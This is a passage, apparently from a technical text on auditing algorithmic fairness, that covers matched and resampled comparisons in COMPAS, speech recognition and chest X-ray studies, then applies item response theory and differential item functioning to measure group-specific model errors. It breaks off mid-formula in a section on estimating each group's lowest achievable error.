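Even when matched groups have equal base rates, a model can meet predictive parity but violate equalized odds. Honenberger and colleagues, however, summarise Beigang's argument as implying that, with perfect matching, an unfair system would fail both criteria to the same extent. Suppose that half of the people in each matched group are positive. The model flags 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives in one group, and 40% and 10% in the other. Flagged people are true positives 80% of the time in both groups, so the model meets predictive parity, yet it misses three times as many positives in the second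 group. With equal base rates, equalized odds implies predictive parity but not the reverse, so an auditor who adopts Beigang's proposal should still check the error rates.

### The test on COMPAS

Honenberger and colleagues tested the idea on data from Broward County. They built ten datasets, five of them matched, and flagged defendants at the same cut-off as ProPublica. Their full set of 8,732 records came from a different ProPublica file than the earlier table did, so the raw figures differ. The gaps below are between Black and white defendants, in percentage points.

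| Dataset | Records | False positive gap | False negative gap | Gap in share of flagged who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 8,732 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 5.1 |
| Random sample, unmatched | 1,670 | 23.9 | 25.9 | 5.1 |
| Battery charges, unmatched | 1,366 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 8.2 |
| Battery charges, matched by adding records | 1,680 | 11.1 | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Battery charges, matched by removing records | 1,052 | 11.1 | 13.4 | 4.5 |
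| Theft charges, unmatched | 1,105 | 16.4 | 13.2 | 3.5 |
| Theft charges, matched by adding records | 1,458 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| Drug charges, unmatched | 1,842 | 27.8 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| Exactly matched pairs | 2,000 | 8.4 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Pairs matched within categories | 2,000 | 12.5 | 17.0 | 7.2 |

To form exactly matched pairs, the researchers repeatedly drew one Black and one white defendant with the same sex, age, number of prior convictions and charge. The gap in false positive rates fell from 22.4 points to 8.4, a little over a third of its original size. Black defendants had the higher false positive rate in all ten datasets.

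The drop to 8.4 is the most striking number in the table but also one of the least trustworthy. The exact pairs match people on age, charge and number of convictions, and such matches are presumably easiest to find among young people with short records. Defendants with more than one prior conviction make up 51% of the full data but only 20% of the exact pairs, while the share of people under 25 rises from 21% to 38%. The pairs matched within broader categories are skewed differently: 93% are men and 75% have more than one prior conviction. Both datasets also repeat records, some up to seven times in the exact pairs and ten times in the broader ones. Honenberger and colleagues recommend against using either dataset.

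The battery and theft datasets are better evidence. The researchers divided the defendants in each into 18 cells by sex, age band and number of prior convictions, then added or removed records at random until both races had the same number in each cell. The mix of defendants stayed close to the original. Matching removed about a third of the false positive gap for battery and a little over 40% for theft. But the samples are small, and with 526 people of each race in the smaller battery dataset, sampling error alone makes the gap uncertain by at least five percentage points in either direction.

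The results only partly support Beigang's proposal. Matching reduced the conflict between the two criteria, but mostly by shrinking the gaps in error rates. The gap in predictive parity fell in three of the five matched datasets and rose in the other two. Neither the false positive gap nor the false negative gap came near zero in any of the five, so the criteria still lead to different conclusions about COMPAS when defendants are matched on these traits.

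Honenberger and colleagues say they can't tell whether matching reduced the gaps by making the comparison more precise or by introducing bias. Matching can add bias by dropping people who have no counterpart or by counting others several times. They also worry that traits missing from the data, such as income, could explain some of the remaining gap. If police charge Black people more readily, matching on prior convictions would understate the unfairness.

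### The same words in different voices

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) is an influential matched audit of speech recognition. It tested five commercial systems, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, on recorded interviews with Black people in North Carolina, Washington, DC, and Rochester, New York, and with white people in two parts of California. The products are from around 2019, so their error rates are out of date, but the study clearly shows the effect successive controls can have.

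The measure was the word error rate, which compares a machine's transcript with a human one:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted, and $N$ is the number of words spoken.

The researchers started with about 4,400 clips from each group. They used logistic regression to predict a speaker's race from age, gender and clip length, then paired clips whose predicted probabilities were within 0.001 of each other, using each clip only once. Matching discarded about half of the clips and nine white speakers, leaving 2,141 clips per group from 73 Black speakers and 42 white speakers.

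On the matched clips, the average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Because the clips were matched on age, gender and length, those factors can't account for the gap. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates (27% and 15%) and Apple's had the highest (45% and 23%). If a transcript is unusable when more than half of its words are wrong, 23% of the clips of Black speakers had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the clips of white speakers. The standard errors, at most 0.5 points, seem to have been calculated as if every clip were independent, which understates the uncertainty because 2,141 clips come from 42 people.

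Koenecke and colleagues checked in two ways whether Black speakers used words or sentences that are harder to predict. The systems' vocabularies included 98% to 99% of the words spoken by each group. The researchers also used publicly available language models to measure perplexity, which is lower when each next word is easier to predict. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 45 for the Black speakers' words and 55 for the white speakers'. By this measure the Black speakers' clips were easier, so adjusting for the difficulty of the wording would probably have widened the gap.

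In the most tightly controlled comparison, the researchers used 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said.

| System | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

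Koenecke and colleagues describe the gap on these phrases as equally large, which is true of the ratio, about two to one in both comparisons. The difference shrinks from 16 points to about 10 because all of the systems did better on the short phrases. By either measure, most of the gap remained when the text was the same, which leaves the sound of the speech as the explanation. The researchers attribute the gap to the part of each system that turns audio into words, and think the likely cause is too little audio from Black speakers in the training data.

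The two groups' recordings differ in more than dialect. The groups lived on opposite sides of the country, and the North Carolina interviews were recorded on cassette in 2004. Human transcribers marked something as unintelligible in 16% of the clips from the Black speakers' collection and 11% of those from the white speakers', though dropping the doubtful clips hardly changed the results. Dialect does seem to explain much of the gap in error rates. A linguist counted features of African American Vernacular English in a sample of 150 clips, and places with more of them had higher error rates. In Rochester, where the features were rare, the median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% and 15% at the two Californian sites. Matching on dialect would therefore have removed much of the gap, but it would also have hidden the shortcoming the study set out to measure.

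The study's matching made Black and white speakers comparable, but not men and women within each race. Error rates were 41% for Black men and 30% for Black women, compared with 21% for white men and 17% for white women. The study also ran a regression on race, age, gender and clip length, which confirmed that the gender gap was larger among Black speakers.

Face recognition needs an extra step because each test case is a pair of photographs. When both show the same person, an auditor can match pairs on the time between the photographs, the lighting and how much of the face is visible. In the NIST evaluation described earlier, comparing only pairs taken the same length of time apart would show whether that gap explained the extra failures for Asian people. When the photographs show different people, difficulty depends on how alike the two people look. Two women of the same age are harder to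 tell apart than a young woman and an old man, so the groups' false match rates are comparable only if their test pairs are equally similar.

### Chest X-rays on resampled test sets

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), Glocker, Jones and colleagues used resampling to re-examine other researchers' finding that models reading chest X-rays more often misclassified sick patients from underserved groups as healthy. The test data came from two large American collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, in which Black patients account for 7% and 19% of the scans. Black patients were younger on average and had a different mix of diseases. In MIMIC-CXR, 16% of Black patients' scans showed a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), compared with 27% of white patients'.

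The researchers resampled each test set so that the three racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and disease rates. They used one decision threshold for everyone, set to give an overall false positive rate of 20%. The results below are from a later version of the paper, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*.

| | Test set | White | Asian | Black |
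|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed as healthy despite a finding, CheXpert | Original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| | Resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Passed as healthy despite a finding, MIMIC-CXR | Original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| | Resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Effusion missed, CheXpert | Original | 23% | 22% | 29% |
| | Resampled | 22% | 20% | 28% |
| Effusion missed, MIMIC-CXR | Original | 16% | 16% | 21% |
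| | Resampled | 15% | 18% | 20% |

The gap between Black and white patients in how often they were wrongly passed as healthy disappeared in CheXpert and fell from six points to one in MIMIC-CXR. But the gap in missed effusions didn't shrink, remaining at six points in CheXpert and five in MIMIC-CXR.

Equalising disease prevalence across groups can't by itself change these rates, because each rate covers only patients with the same label. But resampling can also change the mix of patients with that label. Among the MIMIC-CXR scans with some finding, about 39% of those from white patients and 26% of those from Black patients showed an effusion. Effusions are among the easier findings for these models, so sick Black patients were probably harder to recognise as sick. They were also younger, which may have added to the difficulty because the models associated youth with health. If so, this is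 a real example of groups differing in difficulty, and balancing the diseases and ages mostly corrected it.

The models flagged effusions less often in Black patients than in white patients, whether or not the patients had one. In CheXpert, the false positive rate on the resampled set was 18% for Black patients and 21% for white patients. The models ranked patients about equally well in both groups. AUC, the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for white patients in CheXpert, and 0.90 and 0.89 in MIMIC-CXR. So Black patients mostly received lower scores for the same label, and using one threshold for everyone meant that more of their effusions were missed. Their effusions may have been smaller or harder to see, but the labels don't record severity, so resampling can't show whether they were.

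Balancing a test set by one trait can also create a performance gap in another. On the original CheXpert test set, the model recognised 79% of both healthy women and healthy men. On the set resampled by race, it recognised 78% of healthy women and 82% of healthy men.

The resampled results look more precise than they are. For Black patients in CheXpert, the 95% confidence interval for the share of healthy people recognised as healthy ran from 80% to 88% on the original test set and from 80% to 82% on the resampled one. Drawing the same patients several times provides no new information about Black patients, so the interval shouldn't have become narrower. An auditor can avoid this by repeatedly drawing a new sample of the original patients and balancing each one.

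Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels are a further problem. If doctors systematically misdiagnose one group, a resampled test set will contain the same misdiagnoses, and only careful relabelling can correct them.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Resampling is still used with newer X-ray models. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested Rad-DINO, a general-purpose X-ray model, on MIMIC-CXR in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*. They kept the model fixed and trained three kinds of add-on to detect eight findings. The test set had equal numbers from each demographic group and the same disease rates in each. Gaps between groups remained, and the most accurate add-on did not consistently reduce them. For example, it narrowed the racial gaps for lung lesions but consistently widened them for pneumonia. Only the gaps between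 frontal and side views shrank fairly steadily as the add-ons improved.

Balancing doesn't justify Gupta and colleagues' claim that the remaining differences in AUC can be attributed to the model and not to differences in how common diseases are. AUC compares positive cases with negative ones, so it doesn't depend on how many of each there are. But it does depend on how severe the positive cases are and what other conditions the negative cases have, and they balanced neither.

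*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) approaches the question by changing the information available to the model rather than the test set. Across nine models, AUC differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average. Removing the most accessible traces of race from the models' internal representations lowered overall AUC by only 0.0015, and removing race together with related heart conditions didn't narrow the gap. The gap instead followed differences in how common the findings were in each group. AUC doesn't depend directly on those rates, so the differences probably indicate that the groups' cases also differ in other ways, which is a reason to compare like cases. This evidence isn't conclusive, because more complex methods could still detect race in what remained of the representations.

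A model's performance measures can also be better for the group that receives worse care. In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which surgical patients will still be using opioids long after their operation. Its AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for white patients, although Black patients made up less than 5% of the data. The researchers paired each Black patient in the test data with the one or two most similar white patients, based on the variables that this model and a second opioid model used.

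The AUC for the matched white patients was 0.88 with one-to-one matching and 0.89 with two-to-one matching. The gap was no longer statistically significant, and Ladhania and colleagues conclude that patients' characteristics can explain much of it. The point estimates support this less strongly, because the gap fell from about 0.07 to between 0.04 and 0.05, so more than half of it remained. Matching also discarded most of the white patients, and a gap of the same size is less statistically significant in a smaller sample.

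The part that did disappear probably did so because the Black patients varied more in pain, illness and neighbourhood disadvantage. AUC tends to be higher when people in a group differ more in risk. In the well-documented and sparsely documented groups from earlier, a model that predicted everyone's risk exactly would have an AUC of 0.81 in the first group, where the risks are 10% and 70%, but only 0.55 in the second, where they are 35% and 45%. An auditor who compares AUC between groups without matching is therefore partly measuring how much the people in each group differ from one another.

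In *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025) tested models on 5,911 CT scans from an American trial. One model, Sybil, had an AUC of 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men. Another, Venkadesh21, detected 69% of cancers in white participants but only 39% in Black participants, at a threshold where 90% of people without cancer tested negative. The researchers then compared the groups while holding clinical risk factors constant, and none of the available factors explained either gap.

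They conclude that the gaps may count as unfair bias under the ethical framework they used. But the comparison between Black and white participants is based on very little data. Only 28 of the scans with cancer came from Black participants, and the model caught about 11 of them (39%, with a confidence interval of 23% to 59%). The whole interval is below the white participants' rate, but dividing 28 scans by smoking history, age or type of nodule leaves only a few in each category. With so few cases, the analysis could fail to detect a risk factor that explains a good part of the gap.

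## Estimating difficulty from the answers of many models

Standardisation and matching both need a measure of difficulty, and the datasets of X-rays and lung scans lacked a good one. School examiners also don't know in advance how hard a new question is, but they can estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together from one table of right and wrong answers. An auditor can do the same with a table of many models' answers.

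### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The method is called item response theory, and an "item" is a test question. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test taker an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b$. The chance of a right answer is a logistic function of the difference between them:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

A test taker with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 1. An item's difficulty is the ability at which a test taker has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of answers. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them the same.

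If every model answers every example, Rasch difficulty ranks the examples in the same order as a count of the models that got each one wrong. The method is more useful when models have answered different examples. Suppose only weak models, with an ability of −1, have tried one example and 27% got it right, while only strong models, with an ability of 1, have tried another and 50% got it right. The second example is harder, with a difficulty of 1 compared with 0 for the first, even though a smaller share of models failed it.

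More elaborate versions give each item up to two further parameters. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the fullest common version as

$$P(\text{right}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $c$ is the chance that a very weak test taker answers the item correctly, for example by guessing, and $a$ is how sharply the item separates strong test takers from weak ones. Psychometricians, who study mental testing, call $a$ "discrimination", but the term does not refer to discrimination against people.

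### Questions that are harder for one group

An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group than for another among people of equal ability. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (Suk and Lyu, 2026) gives two examples from school mathematics. In the 1980s, about 27% more boys than girls correctly answered a question about basketball in the SAT, an American college admission test. This raw gap doesn't establish DIF by itself, because the boys and girls who took the test may also have differed in ability. A 2019 New York algebra question required students to know how many wheels a bicycle and a tricycle have, so students still learning English could get it wrong even if they were good at algebra.

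The Mantel-Haenszel procedure separates the two explanations by comparing people with similar total scores. Suppose 400 people from each of two groups answer one item:

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers, group A | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Low scorers, group B | 75 | 225 | 25% |
| High scorers, group A | 225 | 75 | 75% |
| High scorers, group B | 60 | 40 | 60% |

Overall, 66% of group A and 34% of group B got the item right. Among people with similar scores the gap is 15 points, so a little over half of the raw gap comes from group A's having more high scorers. The procedure summarises the rest in one odds ratio. If $R$ and $W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in score band $k$, and $N_k$ is the number of people in it, then

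$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_k R^A_k W^B_k / N_k}{\sum_k W^A_k R^B_k / N_k}$$

The numerator is (40 × 225 + 225 × 40)/400 = 45, and the denominator is (60 × 75 + 75 × 60)/400 = 22.5. The ratio is 2, so at equal scores group A's odds of a right answer are twice group B's. Test makers often convert the ratio to $-2.35 \ln\hat\alpha$, which here is −1.63. A negative value means the item is harder for group B.

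A single ratio can miss an item that favours group A among weak students and group B among strong ones, because the two differences partly cancel. Testers call this non-uniform DIF and can detect it with a logistic regression that lets the gap between groups vary with the score.

The total score is a stand-in for ability that works only if the other items are free of DIF. The items used to put both groups on the same scale are called anchor items. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show how a bad anchor distorts the estimates. Suppose that, on a five-item test, the first three items are equally hard for both groups at equal ability, and the fourth and fifth are easier for group B by 0.6 and 0.8 on the scale of ability and difficulty. A tester who mistakenly uses the fifth item as the anchor assumes that it is equally hard for both groups. The first three items then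 appear 0.8 harder for group B, the fourth appears 0.2 harder, and group B's estimated average ability rises by 0.8. These estimates predict the same answers as the true values, so collecting more answers won't reveal the mistake.

A tester without a trusted anchor can choose the zero point that makes the median shift zero. This recovers the true shifts here because three of the five items are fair, but it would fail if most items favoured the same group. The tester can also remove suspicious items from the score and repeat the analysis until the set of flagged items stops changing. Wallin and Huang warn that a stable set does not guarantee that the remaining items are fair.

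### When the models take the test

In an audit, the groups are made up of the examples that the models answer, not the people answering, as in a school test.

| | School test | Model audit |
|---|---|---|
| Test taker | Student | Model |
| Item | Question | Test example, such as one patient's X-ray |
| Who or what has a group | Student | Example |
| What the auditor looks for | A question that is unusually hard for one group of students | A model that does unusually badly on one group's examples |

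To look for such a model, the auditor adds a term for each combination of model and group. If example $i$ comes from group $g$, the chance that model $j$ gets it right is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j - b_i - \gamma_{jg})}}$$

where $\gamma_{jg}$ is model $j$'s penalty on group $g$. One group, say A, serves as the baseline and has a penalty of zero for every model. Suppose a model would have a 50% chance on an example at its own level of ability. A penalty of 0.5 lowers that to about 38%. The same penalty lowers a 95% chance only to 92%, so it costs the most accuracy on examples that are neither very easy nor very hard for the model.

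### Why a shared failure looks like difficulty

Three models have abilities of 0, 1 and 2. All the examples, from both groups, have a true difficulty of 0, but every model has a penalty of 1 on group B, perhaps because all their developers trained them on data with few people from that group. Their chances of a right answer are:

| | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's examples | 50% | 73% | 88% |
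| Group B's examples | 27% | 50% | 73% |

Suppose instead that group B's examples have a difficulty of 1 and no model has a penalty. The chances in the second row would be the same, because a penalty of 1 and an extra difficulty of 1 subtract the same amount from the same ability. An auditor can add any constant to every model's penalty on a group and subtract it from the difficulty of all that group's examples without changing any prediction. Testing more examples, or more models with the same weakness, doesn't help separate the penalty from the difficulty.

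An auditor who fits the simple Rasch model without penalties will therefore find that group B's examples are harder. If the auditor then compares examples of equal fitted difficulty, the gap disappears and all three models appear to treat the groups alike.

The auditor can still detect differences between the models' penalties. Suppose a fourth model has an ability of 1 and a penalty of 1.5 on group B. It does as well on A's examples as the other model with an ability of 1, but on B's examples it is right 38% of the time and the other model 50%. The auditor can conclude that the fourth model's penalty is larger by 0.5, but the two penalties could be 1 and 1.5, 0 and 0.5, or −0.5 and 0. In the last case, the fourth model treats the groups equally and the others favour group B.

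This is the anchor problem with the roles reversed. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) makes the corresponding point about school tests, where a shift in every item cannot be distinguished from a difference in ability between the groups. As a counterpart to the median rule, an auditor could assume that at least half of the models have no penalty, but that is hard to believe for a rare dialect when most of the models learned from similar text.

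A relative result can still help a hospital choose among four products, since it identifies the one that performs worst on group B relative to its overall ability. Yu, Xi and Shetty's *Differential Parity* likewise assesses the fairness of one set of decisions relative to another, because people disagree about what absolute fairness means.

### Anchors from outside the pool

To measure a penalty that all the models share, the auditor needs some information about difficulty that doesn't come from those models.

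Human answers can help show whether the models share a penalty against one group. If patient human judges find group A's and group B's examples equally hard, but the fitted difficulty for the models is 1 higher for B, then the models probably share a penalty of about 1. This inference assumes that the judges are equally good with both groups' examples, which would be false if one group's examples were in a dialect the judges didn't speak. It also assumes that human difficulty predicts machine difficulty about equally well in both groups. If group B has more photographs of a kind that is easy for people but hard for all the models, the estimated penalty will include the effect of those photographs. That effect is a real weakness in the models, but it comes from the type of photograph rather than the group of the person in it.

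Difficulty scores already exist for some school subjects. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) tested how well ten language models could estimate the difficulty of 1,031 multiple-choice questions from Brazil's national exams. Each question had a difficulty score based on item response theory. An auditor could use such scores as outside anchors, after checking the questions for differential item functioning (DIF) among the students.

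Another approach is to give the models two versions of the same example, one for each group, and assume that the versions are equally hard. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) does this with translated multiple-choice questions. Its Rasch model has one difficulty for each question across all languages and a separate ability for each model in each language. If a model has a 73% chance of answering a question correctly in English and a 50% chance on its translation, the difference in ability is 1, because the question's difficulty cancels out. The phrases that both Black and white speakers had said in the speech recognition audit can be used in the same way. They revealed a weakness that all five systems shared, which a difficulty score based on those systems' own errors would have counted as difficulty.

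### Translated benchmarks

Translation can change how hard a question is, so researchers have begun to test language-model benchmarks for DIF across languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested 102 language models on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 general-knowledge questions in seven languages. They fitted a separate Rasch model for each language and, for general knowledge, also for each of six subject areas.

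Each fit has its own zero point, so the researchers needed anchor items to compare difficulties between languages. They chose the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least from language to language, which gave 63 anchors for the mathematics problems. They used these anchors to align each language's scale with the English one, then tested whether the other 187 problems had become harder or easier in translation.

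| | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Items with significant DIF relative to English, average | 48% | 32% |
| Lowest and highest language | 34% and 63% | 21% and 69% |
| Average shift in difficulty, in either direction | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Swahili had the highest rate on general knowledge, at 69%, while the other five languages were between 21% and 27%. On mathematics, Swahili and Telugu shared the highest rate. These shifts are large, since a change of 1.14 is enough to lower a model's chance of solving a problem from 50% to 24%.

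Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability belongs to particular items and is not a language-wide effect. Their test supports the claim about items but can't rule out a language-wide effect, because aligning the scales on the anchors before the test removes any disadvantage that applies to a whole language. If every Swahili problem were harder by the same amount for every model, the test would detect no DIF. An auditor who wants to know whether models serve Swahili speakers worse needs to measure the disadvantage that the alignment removes.

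The choice of anchors also makes the percentages less certain. The researchers used the same answers to pick the steadiest items as anchors and to test the rest. Wallin and Huang point out that the usual significance tests assume the anchors were chosen in advance, so their error rates are generally wrong when the same data are used to choose the anchors and run the tests. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and different questions may be hard for larger models.

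*The Masked Advantage* treats every difference between languages as a difference in the models' ability, while Dhar and colleagues, using the same kind of data, treat departures from the overall shift as changes in the questions. The models' answers alone can't show which assumption is right for a given question. A bilingual reader might be able to tell by comparing the two versions, for instance by noticing that the translator used an ambiguous word. The design would also suit dialects, with each question written in two dialects instead of translated.

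Auditors comparing groups of this kind are probably safest using the Rasch model, the simplest version of item response theory. In the study, Rasch difficulties had an average rank correlation of about 0.5 between pairs of languages. The discrimination parameter, which measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, had an average correlation of only about 0.1, although it was reasonably stable when the researchers fitted it to two separate halves of the models in one language. A question's discrimination in English is therefore almost no guide to its discrimination in Thai.

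An average correlation also hides differences in how individual questions behave across languages. Difficulty rankings agreed better across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects, yet questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics had the highest rate of differential item functioning (DIF) of the six subject areas, at 45%.

Other researchers have used related methods without testing for DIF in the same sense. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares models' answers to the same questionnaire items in Chinese and English, but cautions that its comparisons, unlike DIF tests, don't adjust for an underlying trait. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looks for DIF between families of models, so its groups are groups of test takers, as they would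 be in a school. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes such work as "still nascent".

An auditor can use the extra term without naming a group in advance. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) places models and questions as points in one space and includes the distance between them in the formula for the probability of a right answer. An auditor could check afterwards whether one group's examples lie far from a particular model. *Rating the Raters* (2026) studies language models as judges of hate speech. It fits an interaction term for each combination of nine models and ten items on a rating form, and 30 of the 90 terms were significant. A positive term means the model is more severe on that item than its overall severity would predict.

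### Fair-IRT measures a different difficulty

Xu, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation with Item Response Theory*, also treat models as test takers and people as items. But their method, Fair-IRT, doesn't use right and wrong answers. The researchers take a person's record, flip the protected attribute, such as sex, and leave everything else unchanged. For a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the response is

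$$1 - |P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{recorded attribute}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{flipped attribute})|$$

If a model gives a woman a 40% chance of a high income, and would give her 55% if her record listed her as a man, the response is 0.85. The response doesn't depend on her actual income.

"Ability" in Fair-IRT is therefore a model's ability to treat people the same after the flip, and "difficulty" is how hard it is for a person to be treated the same. Almost every model gives a person with a difficulty close to 1 a very different prediction after the flip. This difficulty need not be related to how hard the person's outcome is to predict. A model that ignores sex would get a perfect response of 1 for everybody, even if all its predictions were wrong. An auditor who used Fair-IRT difficulty to form strata would be grouping people by how much their sex changes models' predictions, and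 a comparison within those strata could remove the effect the audit was looking for.

Xu and colleagues tried the method on 24 models that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, testing them on 1,000 people. The fairest model by their measure had an ability of 0.945 and an AUC of 0.900, while the most accurate had an ability of 0.883 and an AUC of 0.929. A simple linear model had nearly as high an AUC, 0.913, but an ability of only 0.473, so accuracy was a poor guide to fairness by this measure. The lowest average response was 0.38, which would mean that flipping the recorded sex changed the predicted probability by an average of 62 percentage points, a surprisingly large effect.

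They call a prediction fair if the response is above 0.5. This threshold is lenient because a model can change its prediction by 49 points and still pass. They chose it for simplicity and say it should normally come from knowledge of the field.

Xu and colleagues also divide the unfairness of a prediction into a part from the model and a part from the person. For person 343 in the test set, they attribute most of the unfairness of a linear model's prediction to the person. This is hard to accept, because flipping the sex on a record can change a prediction only if the model uses the recorded sex, and 15 of the 24 models treated person 343 fairly by the researchers' own threshold. A high "difficulty" means that many models in the pool respond strongly to this person's sex, perhaps because of a pattern in the data they all learned from. The researchers themselves say that persistently high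 values may indicate systemic bias.

Fair-IRT also can't work effectively if all the models in the pool are equally fair, according to Xu and colleagues, who warn against choosing only fair ones.

### Testing one algorithm at a time

Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, adapt DIF in a way that needs no pool of models. They return to the roles of the school test. People are the test takers again, and the algorithm takes the place of a single item. In place of ability, the auditor chooses a "fair" variable, meaning one or more characteristics that may legitimately influence the decision. The algorithm has differential algorithmic functioning, or DAF, if people with the same value of the fair variable $W$ have different chances of a decision $D$ depending on their group $G$:

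$$P(D=1 \mid W, G=A) \neq P(D=1 \mid W, G=B)$$

Their example is an algorithm that advises teachers on whether a child should repeat a year of school. If the fair variable is developmental maturity, the algorithm has DAF when it recommends repeating the year more often for Black children than for equally mature white children. DAF is uniform if the odds ratio between the groups is the same at every level of maturity. It is non-uniform if the ratio varies, for instance if the algorithm favours one group among the least mature children and the other among the rest.

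An auditor can test for DAF with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure or a logistic regression, using the fair variable instead of the test score. The same methods can test whether groups differ in errors at equal difficulty if the auditor replaces the decision with whether the model was wrong, and the fair variable with the difficulty stratum. In the hidden-gap example, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure combines the odds ratios for easy and hard examples into a single odds ratio of 2.55.

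Without a pool of models, the result depends on the auditor's choice of fair variable. The single-threshold rule from the example of groups 1 and 2 has no DAF if the fair variable is true risk, but has DAF if there is no fair variable. A biased fair variable, such as a record of arrests, can let an unfair algorithm pass the test.

Suk and Han (2024) extend the method to people who belong to several groups at once in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning*. Wallin and Huang explain that an item may be unusually hard for multilingual girls simply because it is harder for girls and harder for multilingual students. The combination has an effect of its own only if the gap differs from what those two effects would produce together. Psychometricians also have methods that search for the affected subgroups automatically,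 and *FairTree* (2026) applies this approach to audits of machine learning models.

### What causes DIF

DIF and DAF can show that a difference exists, but they don't explain it because they are only associations. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, argues that even unlimited data wouldn't change this. A causal version of DIF, which Suk developed with Lyu, distinguishes two ways a student's group can affect the answer. The group can affect ability, as when students from poor families learn less algebra and so answer fewer algebra questions correctly. It can also affect the answer without affecting ability, as when students in one group stumble over the word "tricycle" though they are as able as the others, and only this second effect counts as a fault in the question.

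This raises the question of what it means for group membership to cause an answer. Suk and Lyu object that it is unclear what a girl would have answered if she had been a boy. They propose replacing group membership with some part of it that people could change, such as exposure to basketball or knowledge of English vocabulary. The tester then asks what the girl would have answered if she'd had as much exposure to basketball as boys typically have. If more exposure would have changed her answer, the test maker can fix the question by writing it about something other than basketball.

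An auditor of speech recognition could divide the gap between groups in the same way, into parts due to pronunciation, wording and recording equipment. The comparison of identical phrases already held wording constant. Recording speakers from both groups on the same equipment would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the equipment.

Suk notes that a causal analysis is only as good as its assumptions about what affects what, and that someone has to judge which causal routes are legitimate. In an audit, that includes judging whether a gap caused by differences in recording quality should count against the model. Causal DIF still needs anchors: Suk and Lyu require each test taker's ability to be known or estimated from items without DIF. Similarly, an auditor who estimates difficulty from a pool of models needs evidence from outside the pool that the models don't all share the same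 weakness.

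## Comparing each group with the lowest error it could have

The best possible predictor is a standard that doesn't depend on any pool of models. The share of a group's cases that it gets wrong with the available inputs is the group's lowest achievable error, or floor, which statisticians call the Bayes error. A group's excess error is its actual error rate $e_g$ minus its floor $e_g^*$:

$$\text{excess error of group } g = e_g - e_g^*$$

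Suppose a model errs on 12% of group A and 18% of group B, and the floors are 10% and 17%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 12% | 18% |
| Floor | 10% | 17% |
| Excess error | 2 points | 1 point |
| Errors per 1,000 people | 120 | 180 |
| Avoidable errors per 1,000 people | 20 | 10 |

Group B has more errors, but group A has twice as many avoidable ones. With the existing inputs, even the best possible model would prevent only 10 errors per 1,000 people in group B.

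Comparing excess error removes gaps that come only from unequal risk or unequal information. In the earlier example, groups 1 and 2 had error rates of 30% and 24%, but both have zero excess error because the single threshold was the best possible rule. The well-documented and sparsely documented groups, with error rates of 20% and 40%, also have zero excess error. Unlike standardisation and matching, this comparison needs no strata or similar cases in the other group, but it does need each group's lowest possible error, which nobody can observe.

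### Estimating the floor

One source of evidence is disagreement among people who label the same cases independently. With $q_i$ as the share of labellers who call case $i$ positive, the estimated floor is

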